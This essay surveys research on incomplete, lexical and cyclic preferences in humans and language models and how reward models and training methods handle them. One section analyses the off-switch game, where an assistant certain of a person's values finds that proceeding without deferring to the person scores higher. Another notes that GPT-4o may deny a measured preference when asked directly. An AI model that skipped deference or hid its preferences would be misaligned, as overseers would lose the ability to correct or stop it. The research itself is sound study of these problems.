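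A control experiment replaced Urn B with a sure €7.50. Only 10% of the 40 participants in the analysis used the coin more than once, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the first result. But some people may like to randomise, since splitting the risk between the urns protects them against a bad mix in Urn B. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) reports a further task designed to separate the two motives. Among participants with the unusual pattern, about half behaved as incomplete preferences predict, about a third behaved as a taste for randomising predicts, and the rest fitted both. So perhaps a quarter of all participants showed clear evidence of a gap. Their gap concerns how likely they are to win, whereas the one Raz sees between law and music is between two kinds of value.

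### Letting people say "I don't know"

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) recruited 639 people online to compare gambles whose prizes depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each of 50 pairs, participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two the same, or say they didn't know. The researchers used the answers, except for the "don't know" ones, to estimate each person's preferences and pick a gamble for them in a later choice that the person never saw. This gave participants a reason to use "don't know" honestly.

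Of the participants, 39% answered "don't know" at least once, and no one did so more than 17 times. These answers made up only about 3% of the total. Participants also seemed to distinguish not knowing from a tie. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and under 1% said they didn't know. They tended to report ties between similar gambles and to answer "don't know" for very different ones, which is where defenders of incomparability expect gaps in people's preferences.

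Uncertainty about the word of the day explains little of this. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact odds, 37% still reported a gap. That leaves uncertainty about how much risk to accept for a larger prize, which is closer to a gap in values than the uncertainty in the urn experiment. In another version, the researchers hid some prizes or wrote them as formulas, and 76% of participants said "don't know" at least once. Some of them may simply have declined to do the arithmetic.

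The same 639 people also compared all the gambles without the option to tie or decline, and they reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when they had that option. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps people aren't aware of, and on that reading 98% of participants have incomplete preferences. That figure is probably too high, because ordinary mistakes could account for many of the reversals. Some pairs included a gamble that paid more whatever the word was, and participants ranked it higher only 89% of the time, even though such pairs are not hard to compare in principle.

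The better evidence for their reading is that reversals were most common for the pairs that other participants most often declined to rank (correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of gambles). But people also make more mistakes when neither option is clearly better. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that in many experiments people choose differently when they face the same risky choice again, which researchers often take as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences.

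Forcing a choice made people less consistent. In the forced version, 4.0% of choices broke transitivity, compared with 1.7% of strict preferences in the free version, or 3.3% if ties count too. Similarly, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues found that people choosing between headsets were more consistent if they could postpone the choice than if they couldn't. In that study, 35% of participants paid a small cost to postpone.

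Forcing people to choose a single option also hides ties. Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people pick one or more items from each of 50 menus of gift cards (*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*). Anyone who picked everything on a menu could receive one of the items at random. Participants picked both items from two-item menus 16% of the time. The choices of 100 participants came reasonably close to a complete, transitive ranking, and 83% of those rankings contained at least one tie. Some of these ties may be pairs the person couldn't compare, since someone who can't rank two gift cards might also be content to receive either.

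None of these designs separates incomparability from vagueness. If Broome is right, someone may say "I don't know" because it is neither true nor false that one gamble is better. Raz would expect the same answer from someone who finds the gambles incomparable.

### Refusals to trade

People don't give a $14 prize lexical priority over a $9 one, so the evidence on lexical priorities comes from moral questions. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who could either pay for a young boy's liver transplant or save the hospital $1 million. Participants were outraged that he would weigh the boy's life against money. They judged him more harshly if he thought about it for a long time, even when he chose to save the boy. When he had to choose between two boys who both needed a transplant, they judged him more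 favourably if he thought for a long time.

Tetlock calls the first kind of choice a taboo trade-off. The outrage fits a lexical priority for lives over money, but it also fits Raz's view that the two are incomparable and that a decent person refuses to compare them. Participants could also be judging character, since someone who hesitates over a child's life may seem untrustworthy whatever the right ranking is. They judged somebody else's choice, so their answers don't show how they would spend a hospital budget themselves.

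Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner tested how firm such refusals are in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000). They asked people who had called a value absolute to think of cases in which the benefits of giving some of it up would justify the loss. Many then stopped calling it absolute. People were also more willing to trade when the harm was small or unlikely.

That second finding counts against a strict lexical ranking, in which even a tiny chance of the worse harm outweighs any benefit. It suggests that many people who say "never" mean "not for anything I can think of". However, someone whose lexical priority applies only above a threshold could also accept a small harm, if they judged that it fell below the threshold. A person who abandons "never" after hearing counterexamples may have realized what they already believed, or may have changed their mind.

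### Cycles in human choices

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) reports the classic experiment on cycles. It used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, each offering a slightly better chance than the one before and 25 cents less. Students saw the chances as shaded parts of a circle, which made small differences hard to judge. Several usually chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, but the better chance between the first and the last. A rule with slack, which ignores small differences in one respect, produces this pattern.

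Tversky chose eight of 18 students for the main experiment because a preliminary session suggested that they might show cycles, so the results don't measure how common cycles are. Each student compared each pair 20 times, and Tversky looked for cycles in the majority choices.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober pointed out in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that circular majorities don't require circular preferences. Suppose a student's ranking is ABC a third of the time, BCA a third, and CAB a third. The student then chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, although every ranking is transitive. Hájek and Rabinowicz's "almost better" relies on the same arithmetic.

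A stricter test is whether the three rates add up to more than 200%. They can't if the student always chooses by some transitive ranking, because any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a circle. Rates of two-thirds each would pass this test, while rates of 75% each would fail. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the results were consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

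This removes much of the evidence for cyclic preferences but doesn't show that people have none. Suppose a student always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but picks the wrong gamble a third of the time. Each rate is then 67%, the same as with the three changing rankings, so the test can't distinguish a fixed cycle with many mistakes from changing rankings with no mistakes.

The case for cyclic value in the spectrum argument depends on different evidence, the answers to Temkin's polls, which are too uniform for random variation to explain well. Voorhoeve's suggestion that people ignore small differences in intensity explains them better. Tversky's students seem to have done something similar with small differences in probability.

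### Ties and disagreement among people who rate AI outputs

People who compare AI outputs often name no winner when the form allows it. Lambert notes that allowing ties changes the data, and contrasts the scale in Anthropic's early project, which had no ties, with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots' replies and can choose a tie. Visitors can also answer that both replies are bad. In about 57,000 votes that the site released for a 2024 competition, about 31% named no winner. With these two options, visitors can distinguish good ties from bad ones, but they can't report that two replies are hard to compare.

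Raters also disagree with one another. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared human and AI judgments of chatbots. Two people agreed in 81% of cases when both named a winner, but in only 63% when ties counted as a third possible answer. Random answers would agree 50% of the time in the first case and 33% in the second.

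Disagreement between people doesn't show that any of them has an incomplete ranking, because two raters may each have a complete ranking and put different replies first. When their labels are pooled to train a reward model, the data look the same as labels from one unsure rater, since each reply wins about half the time in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need the same person to judge the same pair again, or to judge it after a small improvement to one reply.

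### What people say matters and what they reward

A developer could try to find people's priorities by asking for them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares stated priorities with ratings from 1,396 people in a public dataset. Participants first rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity from 0 to 100. They then held several conversations in which up to four language models answered the same opening message, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models, collected in late 2023.

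Answer length had the strongest link with the scores, although the survey didn't ask about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher. Cautious wording made almost no difference (0.05 points), even though participants rated the importance of safety at about 80 on average. Participants who cared more about an attribute didn't clearly give more weight to the text feature Chen and colleagues chose to represent it. The average effect was 0.09 points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25.

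Much of this gap comes from the measures. Cautious phrases, for example, hardly predicted how safe participants thought an answer was. Chen and colleagues also measured each attribute by how other participants had judged answers from the same model. With that measure, people gave higher scores to models that were strong on the attributes they cared about, and the average effect rose to 0.93 points. People therefore seem to know something about what they value but describe it in terms that don't match countable features of a text.

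People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length in their scores, but people's relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict that weight. Neither the requests nor the priorities helped much in predicting individual choices. A model that treated everyone alike ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding the best personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better model that still treated everyone alike raised it by 1.11 points.

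These results can't show whether anyone gives safety lexical priority. Survey respondents rated degrees of importance, and the analysis adds up weighted features, so both methods are built on the assumption that attributes trade off. A low weight on safety is consistent with lexical priority. If four answers to a question about cooking are equally safe, a person who puts safety first will choose among them by length or detail. A proper test would compare safer answers with less safe ones that have larger and larger advantages in everything else.

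### Preferences of language models

Language models can answer thousands of such questions, which makes some of these tests easier. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 language models and asked which one each model preferred, requiring an answer of "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes.

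They then looked for circles among sets of three outcomes. If a model answered at random, about a quarter of the sets would contain one, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets did. A scale with one average utility per outcome also predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. These results are good evidence that these models' choices are close to transitive, at least for everyday outcomes in short descriptions.

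The evidence on completeness is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured it by how consistently a model picked the same outcome, and found that larger models were more consistent. But someone forced to choose between careers in law and music might pick law every time out of habit and still judge neither career better. Consistent answers to forced choices show that a model has a stable way of choosing, but not that it ranks every pair of outcomes.

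Even the large models sometimes picked "A" whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues read this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaged the two orders to get an even split. Averaging made the data fit a scale of utilities much better, which supports the idea that the models had no preference in these cases. But incomparability would produce the same answers. Researchers could distinguish the two by slightly improving one outcome. Suppose a model always answers "A" when choosing between a parrot and a bicycle, and $10 is then added to the bicycle. An indifferent model should now choose the bicycle in both orders, while a model that finds the two incomparable could still answer "A".

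The researchers also estimated exchange rates by asking models to compare different numbers of lives. They calculated that GPT-4o would give up about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and add that the model may deny this preference when asked directly. They fitted the utility of N units of each good with the formula a × ln(N) + b. When a is positive, this curve rises without limit, so by using it the researchers assumed that enough of one good always outweighs any fixed amount of another. The curve often fitted well, but one that levels off beyond the largest number tested could fit equally well, and would allow for cases where no amount of one good is enough to outweigh another.

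Mazeika and colleagues' tests with lotteries also leave open whether models give some outcomes lexical priority. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. One of their examples is a 50% chance of $100, but lexical priority would show up most clearly in whether a model accepts a tiny chance of something terrible in exchange for a small, certain benefit.

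### Does the wording decide the answer?

Critics argue that such answers depend too much on how the question is asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that surveys of language models' cultural values gave highly unstable results across formats. If a model's ranking depends on the format, the model may have no ranking of the outcomes themselves.

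Mazeika and colleagues checked for this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, renamed the options and placed the questions inside long programming tasks. The estimated utilities stayed highly correlated. This is stronger evidence about the broad order of the outcomes than about close comparisons. The answers to two versions of a question can both rank a child's recovery far above a parrot and still differ on many pairs of similar value, where gaps would be easiest to miss. All 23 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current systems.

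### Cycles in models used as judges

Developers also use language models in place of human raters, but the models' verdicts often depend on the order of the replies. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases when they swapped the two replies. A preference for the first reply can create a cycle by itself. If a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, and picks the first reply each time, it ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

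In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yi Xu and colleagues tested whether language models have circular preferences when they judge chatbots. A popular benchmark ranks chatbots by comparing each one with a single fixed opponent, which works only if the judge's preferences are transitive. The researchers found that the preferences weren't transitive, so the ranking depended on the choice of opponent. When they compared every chatbot with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry scores, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

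The small gain suggests that circles in individual judgments do limited damage to a ranking of whole chatbots, since many cancel out over a large number of questions. They may matter more in training, where the system learns from the verdict on each pair. Averaging over both orders removes the circles that come from position alone. Any that remain could come from random errors or from the judge weighing accuracy in one pair and style in another. Researchers can begin to separate these explanations by asking the judge to compare the same three replies many times.

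## Reward models that allow incomparable or cyclic judgments

When raters split evenly over two replies, a standard reward model tends to give the replies equal scores. It does so whether the raters saw no difference or couldn't weigh a gain on one value against a loss on another. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by giving raters more labels and by replacing the single score with several numbers or with a function that compares two replies directly.

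### What a forced choice hides

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that forcing a choice between incomparable options can make a consistent person look careless. In their model, a person cares about two values but has no fixed exchange rate between them. When forced to choose, the person adds the values up with weights that vary slightly from one occasion to the next. They always choose an option that is better on both values, but when each option is better on one, their choice can depend on the weights on that occasion.

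Suppose the first option leads by a on the first value and by b on the second, where a negative number means that it trails. The first value has an average weight of t, and the weight varies around that average with a standard deviation of τ. The probability of choosing the first option is then approximately

Φ((t·a + (1 − t)·b) / (τ·|a − b|))

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability using the normal distribution, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The numerator is the option's average lead, and the denominator measures how much that lead varies with the weights. It varies a lot when the two values strongly favor different options.

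To illustrate the small-improvement argument, let the two weights sum to 1 and average 0.5 each, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the average lead is zero, so the person picks each option half the time. Improving the first option to (11, 0) gives it an average lead of 0.5. The lead's standard deviation is 0.1 × 21 = 2.1, so the average lead is only 0.24 standard deviations, and the person chooses the improved option about 59% of the time. The first option would have to reach (20, 0) to be chosen 95% of the time. Yet the person always chooses (11, 0) over (10, 0), because no weighting favours the worse option.

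No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits these choices. The even split requires (10, 0) and (0, 10) to have the same score, and then (11, 0) would have to beat both equally often. If the person compares each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores give these predictions:

| Choice | Person | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| (11, 0) over (10, 0) | 100% | 85% |
| (11, 0) over (0, 10) | 59% | 75% |
| (10, 0) over (0, 10) | 50% | 35% |

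The scores put (0, 10) well above (10, 0), although the person chose each equally often when comparing the two. The gap arises only because the person kept choosing a slightly better version of (10, 0) over (10, 0) itself.

Shifting weights are a psychological assumption that researchers could test. If people only made random errors of a fixed size, two options with the same average lead would win equally often. In the shifting-weights model, an option that leads by 0.5 on both values wins every time, while one that leads by 11 on one value and trails by 10 on the other wins 59% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti found that people reversed themselves most often on pairs that others declined to rank, which fits the model but doesn't rule out ordinary mistakes.

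### When an assistant defers to a person

Misreading a person in this way could affect whether an AI system accepts supervision. Benavoli and colleagues study a game devised by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the game, an AI assistant can carry out a plan, drop it, or defer to a person, who then allows the plan or switches the assistant off. The assistant aims only to do what is best by the person's values, which it learns from their past choices.

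Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the assistant is certain how the person values the outcomes, and the person sometimes seems to choose wrongly, deferring to the person is never the best action. Suppose the plan leads to (11, 0) and dropping it leads to (0, 10). An assistant that is certain the person weights the two values equally scores these outcomes at 5.5 and 5. The person would allow the plan 59% of the time, so deferring scores 5.3 on average, less than the 5.5 for going ahead without asking. The assistant counts the 41% of choices that stop the plan as errors, although the person made no errors.

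Uncertainty can make deferring worthwhile. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 to the person, dropping it is worth 0, and the person judges plans correctly nine times in ten. Going ahead is worth 1 on average and deferring is worth 1.3, because the person will usually stop a bad plan. If the person were right only six times in ten, deferring would be worth 0.7 and the assistant would go ahead. So uncertainty is necessary for deference to someone who makes mistakes, but it isn't always enough. If asking has any downside, an assistant that is certain of the plan's value won't defer even to someone who never makes mistakes.

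Allowing the answer "incomparable" removes the errors caused by forced choices. The assistant then keeps the two values separate and compares outcomes by Pareto dominance. In the example, the person doesn't judge the plan to be better, so deferring leads to (0, 10), which (11, 0) doesn't dominate. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that no other action dominates deferring to a person who makes no real mistakes.

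This is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. Deferring doesn't dominate going ahead either, so the assistant's preferences permit both. Benavoli and colleagues assume that an undecided assistant takes no action, and the safety of the design depends on that extra rule. If the person makes real mistakes and the assistant has no uncertainty, deferring is still always dominated. (The same paper proposes giving shutdown instructions lexical priority over other tasks.)

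Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned from 30 noisy comparisons. The assistant never deferred when it relied on a single best estimate of the person's utilities, as an ordinary neural network does. It sometimes deferred with each of three methods that track uncertainty, and the choice of method made little difference. The simulated person had only one utility function, so these results support tracking uncertainty but don't test the "incomparable" label.

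### Four labels instead of two

In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties by adding a threshold below which a judge can't perceive a difference. In 1970 Roger Davidson proposed another extension, in which a tie is most likely when two options have equal scores. Researchers have since used both to train language models on tied pairs. But these models have one score per option, so they can't distinguish a conflict between two values from a case in which the options are equally good.

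Drago, Bianconi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a July paper that has also appeared under the title *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add a separate label for such conflicts. A rater can answer that the first option is better, that the second is better, that they are equal, or that they are incomparable. The model gives each option one utility per objective. With two objectives, on which the first option leads by a and b, each label gets a score:

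- First better: (a + b)/2
- Second better: −(a + b)/2
- Equal: α
- Incomparable: γ·|a − b|/√2 + β

The probability of a label is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. Raising α makes ties more common, and raising β or γ makes incomparability more common. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

| Leads | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
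|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |
| (3, 3) | 84% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| (10, 1) | 30% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The first three rows are sensible, but the last is not. An option that leads by 10 on one objective and by 1 on the other is better on both, yet the most likely label is "incomparable". This happens because the score for that label depends on the difference between the two leads, even when the same option leads on both objectives.

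Drago and colleagues show that, with two objectives, keeping γ below about 0.71 prevents this. At γ = 0.6, the option in the last row gets the label "better" about 84% of the time, but the share of "incomparable" labels for (3, −3) falls to 73%. With three objectives, γ must stay below about 0.61, and with four or more, no value of γ meets all of their requirements.

### Why the model is hard to fit

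Developers usually fit a reward model through many small adjustments, each of which reduces its error on the labels. If a Bradley–Terry score is a weighted sum of known features, the error is a convex function of the weights, so the adjustments can't get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

Drago and colleagues prove that if a model with their four labels meets a few basic requirements, its error cannot be convex in the leads. The requirements are that "better" must be the most likely label when an option is far ahead on every objective, "equal" when the utilities match, and "incomparable" when there are large leads in opposite directions.

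The difficulty comes from pairs that raters call incomparable. At γ = 1, leads of (3, −3) and (−3, 3) each give that label a probability of 94%, but leads of (0, 0), halfway between them, give it only 17%. Because a bad explanation lies between two equally good ones, small adjustments may not get from one good explanation to the other. If the procedure settles on the wrong one for some pairs, it may stop at a poor fit overall.

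For two objectives, solving a finite number of convex problems can still find the best fit. Nobody has found an efficient method for three. Drago and colleagues prove a bound on the procedure's error, but when the procedure stops at a poor fit, the bound contains a term that more data doesn't reduce.

### What the labels can identify

Even unlimited labels may not determine the objectives. With one objective, the labels determine every difference in utility, as in the Bradley–Terry model. With two objectives and a fixed γ, they determine a + b and the size of a − b. Enough comparisons then recover both objectives, but not which is which. The developer might learn that one plan is ahead on one objective and behind on the other, but would have to look at examples to see which objective is safety.

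With three or more objectives, the labels still depend only on the sum of the leads and how spread out they are. Leads of (3.3, 0.3, 0.3) and (1.3, 3.03, −0.43) have the same sum and spread, so they give every label the same probability. But with the first set of leads the option is better on every objective, while with the second it is worse on one. More comparisons don't help, because the utilities of all outcomes can be rotated together without affecting any label. The labels therefore may not even determine which options dominate others.

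This is a serious limitation for a model meant to keep objectives separate. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that it may limit how well their method recovers the objectives, or the set of best compromises between them. They suspect that any method using these four labels can handle only a few objectives.

The developer also has to choose the number of objectives before fitting the model. Bianconi's master's thesis, *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, which introduced an early version of the model, explains why this number is hard to infer from the labels. Checking whether k objectives are enough to explain a pattern of incomparable pairs is NP-hard when k is three or more, so no known method stays fast as the number of outcomes grows.

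An upper limit on the number of objectives needed is easier to compute. It is the size of the largest group of outcomes that are all incomparable with one another. But this limit can be far too high. If each of ten driving plans is slightly slower and safer than the one before, all ten are incomparable and the limit is ten, even though two objectives, speed and safety, are enough.

A developer who knows how many objectives there are will often know what they are. It may then be better to ask raters separately which reply is safer and which is more useful, as some researchers already do. This takes more of the raters' time, but it removes the ambiguity about which objective is which. The four labels are more useful when raters can see that two options conflict but can't easily name or separate the considerations.

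So far, the evidence for the model comes from simulations in which an artificial rater followed the model's own formula. In a simple control problem with two competing objectives, Drago and colleagues used the learned utilities to find a range of compromises. On a standard measure of coverage, this range scored 86% as high as the true range with 1,000 comparisons and 96% as high with 5,000. In a separate test, standard methods that discarded incomparable pairs or counted them as ties recovered only one fixed combination of the objectives.

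These results show that the method can work when its assumptions are true. Drago and colleagues know of no suitable dataset in which people used both "equal" and "incomparable". But such answers can be collected, since Nielsen and Rigotti's participants could choose equivalents of both when comparing gambles.

### Comparing two replies without scoring either

This model can't represent cyclic preferences, even though it has several utilities. The option with the higher total is always more likely to get the label "better", and totals, like Bradley–Terry scores, can't form a cycle.

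A pairwise preference model can represent cyclic preferences because it takes both replies as input together and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. It requires more computation because comparing every pair among 100 replies takes 4,950 evaluations, while scoring each reply separately takes 100. The order of the replies can also change the result, even if developers shuffle it during training.

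*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reduces the computation by giving each reply a short list of numbers. If two replies have the lists (p, q) and (s, t), the score for the first against the second is p·t − q·s. Swapping the replies flips the sign, so the order in which they are compared no longer affects which one is preferred. Three replies spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 each beat the next by 0.87, which the usual formula converts to a 70% chance of being preferred. If every reply has 1 as its second number, the score is p − s, and the method is the Bradley–Terry model. In tests on cyclic preferences, the new model was almost always right, while the Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing.

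This method can fail to represent a reply that beats every member of a circle. With two numbers per reply, a reply can beat only those that lie within half a turn of it in one direction. Three replies that form a circle can't all fit into that half-turn, so no fourth reply can beat all of them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that longer lists of numbers help, but that for any fixed length there is some circle whose members can't all be beaten by a single reply. It therefore adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part. A reply with a high enough score then beats every member of the circle, while the cyclic part handles the comparisons among them.

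The combined model scored slightly higher than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark where a model has to identify good replies among several candidates. It averaged 57.6% against 55.9% with a small language model, and 71.0% against 70.1% with a larger one. Removing individual design features changed the average by between -1.1 and +0.6 points, so differences this small may be due as much to design details as to cyclic judgments in the data.

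The benchmark also doesn't measure whether human preferences are cyclic. The theory requires the average of the cyclic part's lists to be zero, but it wasn't, so the cyclic part seems to have learned some ordinary ranking too. The evidence for cycles in individual preferences is weak, so small gains are about what one would expect.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A pairwise model gives no score to maximise, so training needs a different goal. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats training as a game in which two language models answer the same prompt and the one whose reply people prefer wins. The goal is a model that plays a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can improve its chances by changing only its own answers. No rival beats such a model more than half the time. The minimax theorem that gives a fair lottery over a cycle of options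 also guarantees that this equilibrium exists.

The first step is to train a language model to predict which of two replies human labelers prefer. The system in training then writes one reply and a second model writes another. In the paper's main method, the second model is a blend of the current system and the version from before this training. The system's reward is the estimated probability that people prefer its reply, minus the usual penalty for moving too far from the original version.

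Munos and colleagues use an example with three groups of people who disagree to show how this approach differs from a reward model. In one version, 65% of people prefer B to A, 67.5% prefer A to C, and 67.5% prefer C to B. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put A very slightly ahead and predict that 52% of people prefer A to B. Without a penalty, maximising the score means always answering A, although most people prefer B to A. In the Nash equilibrium, the system answers A and B 35% of the time each and C 30% of the time.

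A small change in group sizes can put B slightly ahead. The system that maximises the score then switches entirely from A to B, while the equilibrium moves by only a few percentage points. Whether a system should give different people different answers at random is a separate question.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if a majority prefers one reply to each of the others, the only equilibrium is for the system to give that reply every time. If majorities prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, then at equilibrium the system gives each reply some of the time.

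Nash learning also differs from standard training when there are no cycles in people's preferences. Suppose one writing style produces replies that score 10 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise, while another always produces replies that score 2.5. The first style has the higher average score, 4. But if the Bradley–Terry model is accurate, people will prefer the second style's reply about 55% of the time. Munos and colleagues see such disagreements between average score and preference as a reason to aim for the preferred reply directly.

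That goal has its own danger because it ignores how bad a loss is. A style that gives a clearly better reply six times in ten and a dangerous one the other four times would still beat a style that is always safe. A standard reward model can penalise the dangerous replies more heavily, but only if its scores reflect how bad they are. Scores based on how reliably raters agree often won't reflect that.

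Experiments show a moderate advantage for Nash learning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of training methods, reports that a model trained with a version of the original method won 59.8% of comparisons on a summarisation task against the same model with standard training. A language model judged these comparisons, so the result depends partly on that judge's preferences.

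*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* changes the game during training, emphasising the ordinary ranking at first and the cyclic part later. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges replies and the results are adjusted for length, a system with nine billion parameters won 52.2% of its comparisons after this training. It won 48.8% after training with Bradley–Terry scores and a fixed game, and 38.4% without either kind of training. The two trained versions differ in both preference model and training method, so the 3.4-point gain can't be attributed to the cyclic part alone.

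Other recent work extends the method or its guarantees. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies Nash learning to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) replaces the game with a random process on a network of replies, in which comparisons determine the strength of each link.

The penalty in the original method also shifts the equilibrium away from that of the original game. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that a method without this bias eventually converges quickly to the original game's equilibrium. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible reply a nonzero probability. This condition is demanding for language, because it fails if any reply is worse than another against every opponent.

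Nash learning doesn't recover the information lost in forced choices. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, a pairwise model can match all three percentages in the example with (11, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). But the trained system would always choose (11, 0), because it beats each of the others more than half the time. A person who chooses (11, 0) over (0, 10) 59% of the time may slightly prefer it or may be unable to rank the two, and the pairwise model doesn't distinguish these cases.

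## Building priorities or incomparability into an AI system

The reward models in the previous section infer the structure of people's preferences from labels. A designer can also choose the structure in advance and let the system learn only the details. For example, a company might decide that its delivery robots will put safety before speed, and use human ratings only to learn which driving is safe.

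### Optimising one objective, then the next

In lexicographic reinforcement learning, a system first finds every way of acting that does best on its top objective, then narrows these to the ones that do best on the second, and so on down the list. Suppose a delivery robot ranks safety above speed and can take four routes. Two have a 99.9% chance of avoiding an accident and take 20 and 25 minutes. The other two take ten minutes but are less safe. The robot rules out both ten-minute routes and takes the 20-minute one.

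According to Shakerinava and colleagues, Gábor and colleagues studied learning with lexical priorities in 1998. In 2022 Skalse and colleagues published algorithms for it with proofs of convergence, and Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to city driving. Because two estimates of safety are almost never exactly equal, Wray and colleagues allow each objective some slack, which can let safety decline in small steps.

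Shakerinava and colleagues work out which preferences require such a method. They start from an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any gamble that could lead to it is worse than every gamble that couldn't. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence for all gambles, but continuity only for gambles between safe outcomes.

According to the theorem in Safety First, preferences meet these conditions exactly when two numbers per outcome can represent them. A safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). An option with a 10% chance of disaster and otherwise a utility of 50 averages (−0.1, 45). The first number depends only on the chance of disaster. Hausner's older theorem doesn't specify how many numbers each outcome needs, which Safety First fixes at two.

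Most AI systems act over many steps, so Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Memorylessness. Under this axiom, an event doesn't change how the system ranks the futures that could follow, unless the event ends the process. The system can then plan backwards from the end, as it would with a single reward. Rewards collected before a disaster don't count, so ten points followed by a 10% chance of disaster add only nine.

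They illustrate this with a small map on which an agent moves for four steps. Leaving a green, red or blue square carries a 10% chance of disaster, and the high rewards are on the right. The agent goes left from the green square because that way is safer. From the red square, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right. The agent would still go left from the green square if the rewards on the right were a million times larger, and it would also go left from the red square if the left side were even very slightly safer.

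When rewards are ranked lexically and later rewards count for less than earlier ones, there is always a fixed rule that assigns one action to each situation and is best from every starting point. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't depend on continuity. These results concern what to aim for, and Shakerinava and colleagues propose no new training method. They describe lexicographic optimisation as challenging and note that objectives nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice.

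### Setting a limit on harm

Other developers set a limit on harm and make the system as helpful as they can within it. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier method of this kind, Safe RLHF, to models that take images as well as text. Its dataset records separately which of two answers is more helpful and which is safer, because a single label for the better answer would mix up the two judgments. A flat refusal, for example, is safe but unhelpful. The dataset also grades harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe.

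To keep harm within the limit, training reduces the reward by the amount of harm times a weight. In the standard version, the weight rises while average harm is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose a chatbot can answer in a bold style, with a helpfulness of 10 and an expected harm of 0.2, or in a cautious style, with a helpfulness of 4 and no harm. Three methods lead to three different results:

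| Method | What the chatbot does | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety has lexical priority | Always cautious | 4 | 0 |
| Fixed penalty of 20 per unit of harm | Always bold | 10 | 0.2 |
| Average harm of at most 0.1 | Bold half the time | 7 | 0.1 |

With the limit in place, the weight on harm settles at about 30, where the two styles score the same (10 − 30 × 0.2 = 4). At any given moment, the chatbot is still maximising a single number, so a large enough gain in helpfulness makes up for harm. Once average harm is within the limit, the chatbot has no reason to reduce it further.

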